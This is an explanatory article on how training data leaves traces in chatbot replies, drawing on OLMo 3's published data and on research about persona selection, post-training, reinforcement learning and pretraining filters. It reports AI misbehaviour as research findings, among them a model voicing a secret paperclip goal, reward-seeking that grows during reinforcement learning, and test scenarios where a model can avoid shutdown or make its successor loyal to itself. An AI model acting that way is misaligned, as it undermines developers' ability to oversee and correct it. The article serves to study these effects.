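# How training data shapes what chatbots say, and how its sources show in their answers

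## From a text collection to a chatbot's reply

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Most of today's chatbots run on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set those numbers by training the model, first on an enormous collection of text and later on sample conversations and rewards for good replies. The training text shows in the chatbot's replies, even though nobody writes them in advance. A trace is any feature of a model's output that depends on particular training data, such as a sentence the model reproduces word for word, a political slant, or a mistaken claim to be another company's product.

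Tying a trace to its source is hard, partly because a model goes through many rounds of training before anyone chats with it, and partly because most companies keep their data secret. OLMo 3 is an exception. Its maker, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, published the data and code for every stage, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe how they put the data together. The model comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. A "Think" variant writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an "Instruct" variant answers directly. The smaller Instruct model went through seven rounds of training. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write.)

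| Stage | Dataset | Amount | Largest parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix | 5.93 trillion tokens | web pages 76%, scientific PDFs 14%, code 7% |
| Midtraining | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | 100 billion tokens | web pages 27%, code 20%, mathematics 19%, questions with answers 14% |
| Extension to long texts | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix | 50 billion tokens | midtraining text 66%, long scientific PDFs 34% |
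| Supervised fine-tuning, with reasoning | Dolci Think SFT | 2.27 million examples | mathematics and science 42%, code 30% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, direct answers | Dolci Instruct SFT | 2.15 million examples | puzzles and reasoning tasks 22%, chat and exact instructions 21%, code 15% |
| Preference training | Dolci Instruct DPO | 260,000 pairs of replies | chat and exact instructions 28%, code 16% |
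| Reinforcement learning | Dolci Instruct RL | 172,000 prompts | mathematics 37%, chat 29%, exact instructions 22% |

Most commercial chatbots are larger than OLMo 3, and their makers publish far less about them, so OLMo 3 illustrates the general process but not the exact steps other developers follow.

### Pretraining and midtraining

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Each training example is a single document, such as the text of a web page, with nothing in it to mark a question or an answer.

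Ettinger and colleagues heavily filtered the web pages in Dolma 3. They started from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering out spam, adult content, documents of odd lengths and languages other than English cut these to under 39 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored every page for quality. Ai2 had trained it on examples of good text that included chatbot conversations and explanations from Reddit, so the style of chatbots influenced the choice of web pages before OLMo 3 was trained on any chats. Ai2 included the highest-scoring pages up to seven times and left out many of the lowest-scoring ones. It also sorted the pages into 24 topics, including politics, and raised the share of science and software because small trial models scored better with that mix.

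Midtraining comes at the end of pretraining and uses less text, which the developers choose more carefully. It can still have a large effect. For OLMo 3, it added under 2% to the number of tokens, but the 7-billion-parameter model's average score in mathematics rose from 23.5 to 59.8.

Midtraining also uses a different kind of text. Ai2 labels about 58% of the midtraining tokens as synthetic, meaning that a program or another model generated or rewrote them. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions, and Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote web pages about mathematics. These early stages produce a base model, which continues any text it is given and does not yet behave as an assistant.

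### Post-training

Post-training covers all the later stages, which turn the base model into an assistant. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts with replies to imitate. Each example has a fixed layout, with special markers that open and close every message and label its speaker. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, comes first, followed by the user's message and then the assistant's. Ai2's *Olmo 3 7B Instruct*, the model's public description, illustrates the layout with a user who asks whether a dinosaur or a cow named Moo Moo would win a fight. The assistant's message begins by calling this "a fun and imaginative question". The model still processes all of this as one string of tokens, and a chatbot's reply is whatever continuation it produces after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

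People wrote many of the prompts, including over 300,000 in the Instruct set that come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Other models wrote most of the replies. For the reasoning round, Ettinger and colleagues took solutions in mathematics and code largely from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and replies to chat and safety prompts from DeepSeek R1, both Chinese models. For the direct-answer round, they replaced old replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. It makes provenance (where a piece of training data came from) harder to trace, because a phrase in an OLMo reply may come from GPT-4.1, and through it from data that OpenAI has never published.

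Preference training uses examples that pair a better and a worse reply to the same prompt, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. For many of its pairs, Ai2 used a reply from Qwen3 32B as the better one and a reply from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, as the worse. For others, GPT-4.1 graded four replies from a pool of models, and Ai2 kept the best and the worst. The contrast between the replies seems to matter a lot. When the team trained its Think model to imitate more of Qwen3 32B's reasoning, performance fell, but the same kind of text helped when it was paired with a weak model's attempt as the worse reply. A trace from this stage may therefore come from the difference between two replies, and a search through only the preferred replies could miss it.

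Reinforcement learning has no replies to imitate. The dataset holds prompts and a means of scoring answers, and the model writes the answers itself. Such an answer is a rollout. OLMo 3 produced eight rollouts for each prompt. Programs checked mathematics against a reference answer, ran code on test cases and verified that a reply had obeyed exact instructions, while Qwen3 32B scored chat replies between 0 and 1. The training signal for rollout *i* is its advantage over the group:

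*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*₈)

where *r* is the score. Suppose two of the eight rollouts solve a problem and score 1, and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25. The two correct ones get +0.75 and become more likely, and the six wrong ones get −0.25 and become less likely. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the system drops the group.

Rollouts and other model outputs can also be reused in later training. Ettinger and colleagues used an older Ai2 model, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, to generate the exercises they inserted into long documents for OLMo 3, and replies from OLMo 2 models went into the pool for the preference pairs. Habits of the older model can therefore carry over to the new one. OpenAI has also described rollouts re-entering the training of its own chatbots.

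### Four kinds of trace

The clearest trace of training data is copied text. A poem or licence notice that appears many times in the data may reappear nearly word for word in a reply. Formatting can be copied too. In a trial run, Ettinger and colleagues included the special chat markers in midtraining text, and the resulting model kept printing them. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the grading program could no longer find the answers. A version with the same layout in ordinary words scored 46.02, which indicates that the markers, not the layout, caused the drop.

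Vocabulary and style are harder to trace to any one document. Reply length is one aspect of style that is easy to measure. In a fifth of the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, the preferred reply was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, and models trained on such pairs become long-winded. Ai2 limited the difference to 100 tokens in its chat pairs, and the model's replies then became much shorter.

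Training data also affects what a model says about itself. A model trained to imitate GPT-4.1 may say that OpenAI made it. Ai2 removed training replies that mentioned other developers and added 290 prompts about OLMo's identity to the reasoning set. Ettinger and colleagues write that getting a heavily distilled model to identify itself correctly takes "a meaningful amount of data work and system prompt design".

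Opinions and dispositions that a model picks up from its training data are the hardest to spot, because they needn't appear as any particular phrase. Ai2 evidently expected some to carry over, because it filtered out reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. Willingness to refuse is one disposition that has been measured. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests in disguise, the 7-billion-parameter model withstood 23.4% of requests after the reasoning round of fine-tuning and 80.9% after the direct-answer round that followed. Both rounds drew on the same three collections of safety prompts, with about 90,000 examples in the first and 110,000 in the second, so the presence of safety data alone can't explain the jump. The second round also removed the written reasoning and added about two million other examples. Fine-tuning clearly changed the model's willingness to refuse, but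 we can't tell from these two figures which examples changed it.

### Other sources of a reply

Some features of a reply look like traces of the training data but come from another source. When a chatbot talks about itself, that source is most likely the system prompt. Ai2's *Olmo 3 7B Think* gives a default system prompt that introduces the model as Olmo, built by Ai2, with a date cutoff of December 2024, so a user who asks for the model's name may just be getting that text back. The default prompt for the Instruct model mentions only a helpful assistant that can call functions. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3 & Olmo Hybrid*, the institute released the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model without an identity prompt but adds one in its own public demonstrations. The same model could therefore give the right name on Ai2's site and a wrong one elsewhere.

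Many chatbots also search the web or a database before they answer. Ettinger and colleagues tested OLMo 3 Instruct 7B on a sample of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It answered 3.3% correctly from its parameters alone and 79.2% with search and browsing. Most of those correct answers must have depended at least partly on pages the system had just fetched. So when a sentence in a reply also appears in a training document, the chatbot may have read it on the current version of the page rather than learned it in training.

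Finally, a feature of a reply may come from chance rather than the training data. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A temperature setting below 1 shifts the draw towards likelier tokens, and a top-p setting of 0.95 restricts it to the likeliest tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Ai2 ran most of its chat tests at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and even average scores on whole tests varied between runs. The standard deviation was about 1.5 points for GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and about 0.2 for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

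Single replies vary far more than that. Suppose a chatbot gives another company's name in 2% of conversations. One screenshot proves that the reply is possible, and only many repetitions can show that it is rare. (Chance is a rival explanation only up to a point, since training set the probabilities from which the software draws.)

### What outsiders can know about commercial chatbots

Anyone can inspect Dolma and Dolci, but nobody outside the company can inspect the training data of most commercial chatbots. Two laws now require some disclosure. One, the European Union's AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This duty began on 2 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models*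 (2025) begins with the provider, the model, the types of data and their overall size. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives the aim as a "common minimal baseline".

California's law, AB 2013, has required what the legal commentator Bahrad Sokhansanj describes as high-level summaries since 1 January 2026. It lists 12 categories of information. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI met them with a short summary that touches on each, while Anthropic published a more structured document. According to a legal update on Mondaq, Google also published by the deadline, and the law sets out no specific penalty or means of enforcement.

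Elon Musk's company xAI instead sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law. In its complaint, xAI argued that its training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds (AI Law Wiki, *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026*, 2026). xAI appealed, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy expected a decision later in 2026, according to its guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

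Neither law requires companies to publish the documents themselves, which limits what anyone can claim about cause. To show that a certain text produced a certain habit, researchers need to know that the text was in the data, and ideally how often and at which stage. They also need a second model that differs only in lacking the text, which is harder to get. Ai2 could trace the problem to the chat markers because it did small training runs with and without them. Repeating the full training would be much harder, even for Ai2. Ettinger and colleagues put the 32-billion-parameter Think model at about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, or $2.75 million, and the data mix they released is a reconstruction of what the training run sampled. Outsiders studying a commercial chatbot have only its answers and a published summary. They can compare the answers with text that the developer probably used,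 but a match doesn't show whether the model learned the phrase from that text, from another model's imitation of it, or from a copy somewhere else.

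## Theories of why training data leaves traces

Researchers looking for traces of training data need some idea of which traces to expect. The main theories overlap, and more than one may be right, but they predict different results in some cases that experiments can check.

### Guessing the source of a text

It is easier to predict the next word of a document if you know what kind of document it is. After "the door creaked open", a ghost story and an advertisement for hinges go different ways. A model that predicts text well therefore has to use the words so far as evidence about their source, and we can write its predictions as a mixture:

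*p*(reply | prompt) = Σₖ *p*(*k* | prompt) × *p*(reply | prompt, *k*)

Here *k* stands for a kind of source, such as fiction, news or conversations with an assistant. The first factor is the weight of that source given the prompt, and the second is the probability that such a source would continue with the reply. (A real model needn't store these weights anywhere as separate numbers.)

Take an example with invented numbers. Fiction starts with a weight of 0.10 and ordinary assistant talk with 0.90. A user then writes something dramatic, say that engineers will erase the assistant at midnight, and this prompt is 20 times likelier in fiction than in assistant talk. By Bayes's rule, fiction's new weight is

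(0.10 × 20) / (0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.69

so the reply will probably follow the conventions of a story. If post-training has first cut fiction's starting weight to 0.01, the same prompt raises it only to 0.17. But a prompt 200 times likelier in fiction would still bring it up to 0.67.

On this account, post-training can hide a trace of the pretraining text without removing it, and an unusual prompt can bring it back. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example from Claude Opus 4, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked the model what set it apart from other assistants and began its reply with a private thought about not revealing its secret goal. The model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training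 encouraged that goal.

A coin-flip test is evidence against the strict form of the account, in which fine-tuning only changes the weights of different sources. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of its favourite tasks for heads and one of its least favourite for tails, and cut the message off just before the result. A pure predictor of text should give a fair coin even odds, but the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants of the test, its base model typically put around 50% on each outcome. Changing the weights of sources can't easily explain the fine-tuned model's bias towards heads, since few kinds of text contain coins that favour the assistant.

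### Characters from the pretraining text

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in the same essay, is related to the mixture account but looser. A persona is a character, with its own manner and values, that a model can voice. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many personas, because predicting a story or a forum thread requires some grasp of what the people in it want. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the persona users mostly talk to.

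This implies that training a model to give a particular reply to a prompt should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would reply that way. Training on plain statements about the Assistant should also change how it behaves. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, though this training included no German replies.

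The account also predicts that chatbots will sometimes show odd traits left over from human characters. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The blazer is better evidence for the account because most texts about sugar are by humans and use "our", so the mixture account explains the sugar answer's wording just as well without any character.

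Evidence from inside models is harder to explain in other ways. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that separates Assistant-like characters from others. Pushing a model's activity away from the Assistant-like end seemed to make the model stop identifying as an AI. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional humans, so post-training can't have created it. Marks and colleagues, who also cite this work, caution that features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much post-training reuses existing features.

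Proponents of the persona selection model are also unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to keep users engaged. It might learn to switch to whichever persona holds a given user's attention, even if no single persona aims to do that. No character in the pretraining text would have this disposition, so a clear example of it would be evidence against the persona selection model as a complete account.

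When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered "No", and then reversed itself. They attribute this to the model failing to portray a character well. They may be right, but strange mistakes like this are a poor test of that explanation, because it could account for almost any odd reply.

A better test of persona selection uses data that carry no evidence about character. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, list earlier experiments in which one model passed a hidden trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, to another through bare sequences of numbers. No kind of person is more likely than another to write those particular numbers, so a mathematical argument about models that share a starting point explains this result better than persona selection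 does.

### How much post-training adds

Persona selection fits well with a broader view that post-training mostly draws out what a base model can already do. The best-known version of this view comes from Zhou and colleagues, who fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 examples in 2023 and found that the result, LIMA, followed instructions well. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", while fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, fine-tuning conversations should leave traces mainly in layout and style, while traces in facts and skills should come from pretraining.

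Later tests support the part about style better than the part about skills. According to *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), Raghavendra and colleagues found in 2024 that format and style stop improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more data. Similarly, in the 2026 paper's own experiments on a small OLMo 2 model, a little fine-tuning on form alone was enough to teach the form, and reasoning improved later, during reinforcement learning.

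Another test, in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), isolated the shallow part of what a model gains in post-training and added only that part to a base model. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but the model still fell short of the fully post-trained one on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

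Part of the disagreement comes from loose terms such as "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. Let *T* be a task, δ a target score and θ the model's parameters. Then:

- *C*(*T*, δ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score δ on the task.
- *C*(*T*, δ | θ) is the same length when the program can also use the model.

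The hypothesis is then that, for many tasks, the first length is large and the second is small. The program has to include whatever adapts the model, whether compressed training examples, extra parameters or a prompt. No method can compute the shortest length in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs, whose lengths set an upper limit on it.

The researchers tested mathematics, translation and instruction following on OLMo 3 and another open model, SmolLM3. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude. So the base model already held most of what it needed, but a gigabyte is far more information than it would take to teach a model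 how to format its answers.

Even a short program can matter a great deal. In plain English text, 151 kilobytes is about 25,000 words, enough to describe a political slant or a set of values. This form of the hypothesis concerns the size of a change, and a small change to a chatbot could still be the one users notice most.

An ability that post-training built with no help from the base model would count against this theory. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Guo and colleagues found that models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data, but Donoway and colleagues found that small pretrained models seem to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. The question is hard to settle with ordinary models because nobody can check everything a base model might have done. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam,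 Patel and Saxe (2026) avoid this problem by using an artificial world of symbol-rewriting rules, where they know exactly what the pretraining data contained and can check every step the model writes. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, the model solved problems they had held out of training.

### Drift back towards pretraining

If post-training changes a model only superficially, later training might undo it. Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that this happens and that the model then returns to its pretraining behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity. They treat the model as a text compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. The model's limited capacity is shared between its datasets, and they reason that training on new data worsens compression least for the largest dataset,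 which is the pretraining data.

They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one:

*F* ∝ |*D*ᵢ| × Δ*D*ᴋʟ

|*D*ᵢ| is the size of dataset *i* and plays the part of stiffness. Δ*D*ᴋʟ is the change in the distance between the model's predictions and that dataset, and plays the part of the stretch. Because *F* is the same for every dataset, a dataset a thousand times smaller moves about a thousand times further away.

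Suppose that OLMo 3's 2.15 million direct-answer examples average 1,000 tokens each (an invented figure). The pretraining data, at 5.93 trillion tokens, is then about 2,800 times larger. A little further training on other data would move the model roughly 2,800 times further from those examples than from its pretraining text.

That ratio is probably too simple. The theorem behind it assumes that the model compresses all the data together, but developers train models in stages, and the order and choice of text matter. For example, OLMo 3's short midtraining stage improved its performance in mathematics.

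Ji and colleagues saw the pattern they expected in their experiments. Under further fine-tuning, the performance gained in post-training fell quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model was close to its pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. A large model would count as evidence against elasticity if it kept its post-training behaviour through a lot of unrelated fine-tuning, or if it drifted toward behaviour its base model had never shown.

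Unlike elasticity, persona selection predicts that where a model drifts depends on the content of the new data as well as the amount. Marks and colleagues point out that training a model on insecure code can make it malicious in general, but not when the training prompts ask for insecure code. The replies are essentially the same in both cases, so elasticity alone doesn't explain the difference. Elasticity better explains why some models have lost their safety training after fine-tuning on harmless data, since such data need not suggest a bad character.

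### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a trait has to start from something the model already does in some of its rollouts, but it can then spread without being useful. Suppose four of eight rollouts solve a problem, which gives each correct one an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. Three of the correct rollouts and one of the wrong ones happen to have a cheerful tone. The cheerful rollouts' advantages sum to 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = +1, and the others' sum to −1, so this step favours cheerfulness whether or not it helped solve the problem. If the link was luck, later groups of rollouts will tend to cancel the effect, but if cheerful rollouts keep scoring better for any reason, the trait will spread.

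Teun van der Weij and colleagues, who want to measure such pressures, introduce trait selection decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). This is a formal framework for describing what makes a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. A trick for passing a certain kind of coding test gets no reward on a translation task, but working out what the grader rewards could be rewarded on both. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough extra variety in training likewise lets reward-seeking reasoning prevail, even if it starts out rarer.

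How common a trait is before reinforcement learning also affects how much it grows, as the "rich-get-richer" dynamics in Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrate. A trait that appears in 30 of 100 rollouts has 30 times as many chances to earn a reward as a trait that appears in one. A habit from pretraining or early fine-tuning could therefore become much stronger during reinforcement learning even if the data for that stage contain no example of it, and searching the reinforcement learning prompts would not reveal its source.

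The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions chose what the grader preferred more often. They also tried the method on a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its grading, and the average shift towards the grader rose from 33% to 86%. But vigji (2026) repeated the test on OLMo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect.

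That failure is only weak evidence against the framework, because OLMo 3's reinforcement learning was mostly mathematics, chat and following exact instructions, and may not have been varied enough. Stronger evidence would be a test that used a wider range of tasks with the same amount of computing and still found no increase in strategies that work across them.

It is also unclear what reinforcement learning selects. According to persona selection, it selects whole characters, so traits should occur together roughly as they do in people. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests a smaller unit, a computation inside the model that influences its actions and that particular contexts can activate. If reinforcement learning selects these patterns, one could spread without the traits that usually accompany it in a person. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly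 and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios also improved behaviour outside the training domains. Persona selection predicts this directly, but smaller patterns could also produce it if the rewarded ones were general enough to operate in other domains.

### Scoring the predictions

Most of these theories were proposed after the results they explain, so predicting results in advance is a fairer test. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest on the forum LessWrong that tried this. The organisers fine-tuned models to show more or less of each of 24 traits, then measured how all 24 changed. Entrants could submit either predictions or a written theory, which Claude turned into predictions. The score was a rank correlation, where about 0 meant the predictions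 carried no information and 0.85 was the highest possible score.

An entry based on persona axes scored 0.19 and one based on human psychology scored 0.30. The best outside entry, Quine, scored 0.36 or 0.28, depending on how the organisers treated the cells it left blank. Reasoning about a model as if it were a person, as Marks and colleagues recommend, evidently helps somewhat, but all these scores are far below the ceiling. A low score could also come from a poor write-up of a good theory.

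Ye and colleagues think that the theories need many more test cases. They built a collection of 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but have side effects. Machine learning researchers who were given a sample of 64 correctly predicted a behaviour the data would cause 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model got 86% on the same sample. The team had searched for datasets with surprising effects, so people may do better on ordinary data.

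## Experiments that change the pretraining text

Some researchers have trained models that share a design and go through the same steps but differ in whether their data included a certain text. Any difference in the models' answers must then come from the text or from chance. (Training starts from random parameters and takes documents in random order, so even two runs on the same data give slightly different models.)

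*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), an early experiment of this kind, compared models trained on data with different amounts of toxic text filtered out. Models trained on heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxic text. Later experiments have found the same kind of trade-off.

### Text about AI systems

Much of what people write about AI, from films to research papers, describes machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes a model more likely to act that way. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining, in four versions:

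- The unfiltered model had the ordinary text.
- The filtered model had the same text without most documents about AI.
- The bad-examples model had the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave, which made up about 1% of the tokens.
- The good-examples model had the ordinary text plus a similar amount about AI systems that behave well.

The filter matched words, rejecting any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", or that mentioned an AI or a robot along with a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the team filled the gap by repeating documents that had passed. "Machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most common triggers, so the filter also removed a lot of ordinary computer science.

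To measure the effect, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. One action is always misaligned, meaning it conflicts with what developers and users intend, and offers the model being tested something useful, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own.

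Claude based 2,671 of the questions on essays, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety. Other models then wrote the nearly 15 million synthetic documents around these questions. For each question, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation behaves well and about as many in which it behaves badly. The documents included news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no documents written around them, so they test whether the effect spreads to questions the documents weren't based on.

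The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training. Every model had the same post-training, which used Ai2's fine-tuning conversations and preference pairs for OLMo 3 Instruct, without reinforcement learning. The models in the last two rows were trained on the synthetic documents only in a final billion tokens added after midtraining.

| Model | Before, questions with documents | Before, held-out questions | After, questions with documents | After, held-out questions |
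|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Bad examples | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good examples | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Bad examples, at the end only | 74% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
| Good examples, at the end only | 1% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

### What the two-option test measures

A model that doesn't understand the questions and guesses will score 50%. So will one that always picks the first option, because the team asked every question in both orders and averaged the results. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards the first option, so its 45% may reflect confusion more than any leaning towards misbehaviour. The same may be true of the bad-examples model's 51%, since that model did no worse than the unfiltered one on held-out questions.

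Guessing can't explain the scores of 9% and 6%, or of 74% and 68%. The questions aren't ambiguous either, at least to a strong model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. So text about AI can clearly shift a model's choices in either direction. The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is weaker, because it rests on the filtered model, whose training data also lost a lot of computer science text and repeated other documents.

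It is also unclear how far the effect would carry over to real tasks. The held-out questions had no matching documents, but Claude wrote them in the same format and about the same kinds of risk. A good score on them shows that the model learned more than the answers to particular questions, but not how it would act over hours of work with real tools, which models of this size can't do.

Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a steadfast AI companion, and found it far less effective than the documents written around the test questions. They suggest that this is because most of a story's tokens describe plot and scenery, and few describe how the AI behaves. But the novels also had little to do with deception or shutdown, so the main result could equally depend on how closely the documents resemble the test.

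The good-examples model's 12% is hardly better than the scores of two ordinary models, Ai2's OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, which chose the misaligned action 13% and 14% of the time after their own post-training. Neither was trained on these documents, but both had far more training overall, which seems to have been enough to reach about the same score.

### Why bad examples helped

The bad-examples model had the highest rate of the four main versions before post-training, but afterwards did better than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. This result does not fit well with the simple idea that a model copies whatever behaviour its data describes. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, drawing on *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

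The idea concerns how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity, and because there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for concept *i* as

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. If *E*ᵢ is 0, developers can adjust the concept without disturbing any other. If it is 1, they can't adjust it without changing another concept just as much. In a tiny model with 12 features and only four dimensions, features that were rare in the data overlapped most, and the overlap fell as the researchers added more examples of them.

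They then trained language models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, with two training runs for each mix. Base models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text. But simple classifiers that took the model's internal activity as input also got better at separating toxic from harmless text, by about one percentage point on average, and more parts of the model specialised in the distinction.

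Including some toxic text in pretraining made toxicity easier to remove. Li and colleagues trained models on different amounts of 4chan text, then shifted each model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity as it wrote. With this correction, toxicity was lowest in models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text and higher in those trained on more or none.

Something similar may have happened to the bad-examples model, but this can't be the whole explanation. The safety conversations in Ai2's data mostly concern dangerous requests and toxic language, not deception or the pursuit of power, so it isn't obvious what in post-training would have targeted the bad behaviour. The model's rate of misaligned choices also fell sharply early in midtraining, before any post-training and while the training data still included bad examples at the same rate. Tice and colleagues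 found no clear reason for this early fall.

Timing or quantity must also matter, because bad examples added only at the end had a lasting effect in the other direction. The model trained this way made misaligned choices 48% of the time after post-training, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model. Good examples helped no matter when they were added. Each version was trained only once, so chance may account for some of these gaps.

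The experiment also counts against elasticity, the tendency Ji and colleagues describe for models to drift back towards their pretraining behaviour, at least in models of this size. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, the rates mostly stayed where post-training had left them. But the good examples gave no lasting protection against harmful data. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four main versions became misaligned well beyond those subjects.

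### What filtering removes

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without documents about areas of biology that someone could misuse. Their strictest filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. On the harder of two tests of the removed subjects, the filtered models scored no better than guessing, and they showed no loss of general ability. Tice and colleagues later used the model trained without filtering as the starting point for their own unfiltered version.

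The knowledge was also hard to put back. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added in post-training had withstood. This fits the view that post-training often hides what a base model knows without removing it, whereas a filtered model never learned the facts, so fine-tuning has nothing to uncover.

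The filtered models still did well on questions about the missing information when given a passage that contained the answer. So filtering had removed facts but not the general ability to read biology text and reason from it, and a chatbot with web search could get many of the facts back.

Replacing the facts with false ones didn't help either. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers with errors and added the results to the end of pretraining, but this did no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the papers didn't form a coherent false picture because Claude had rewritten them one at a time, and that biology-like text helped the models guess.

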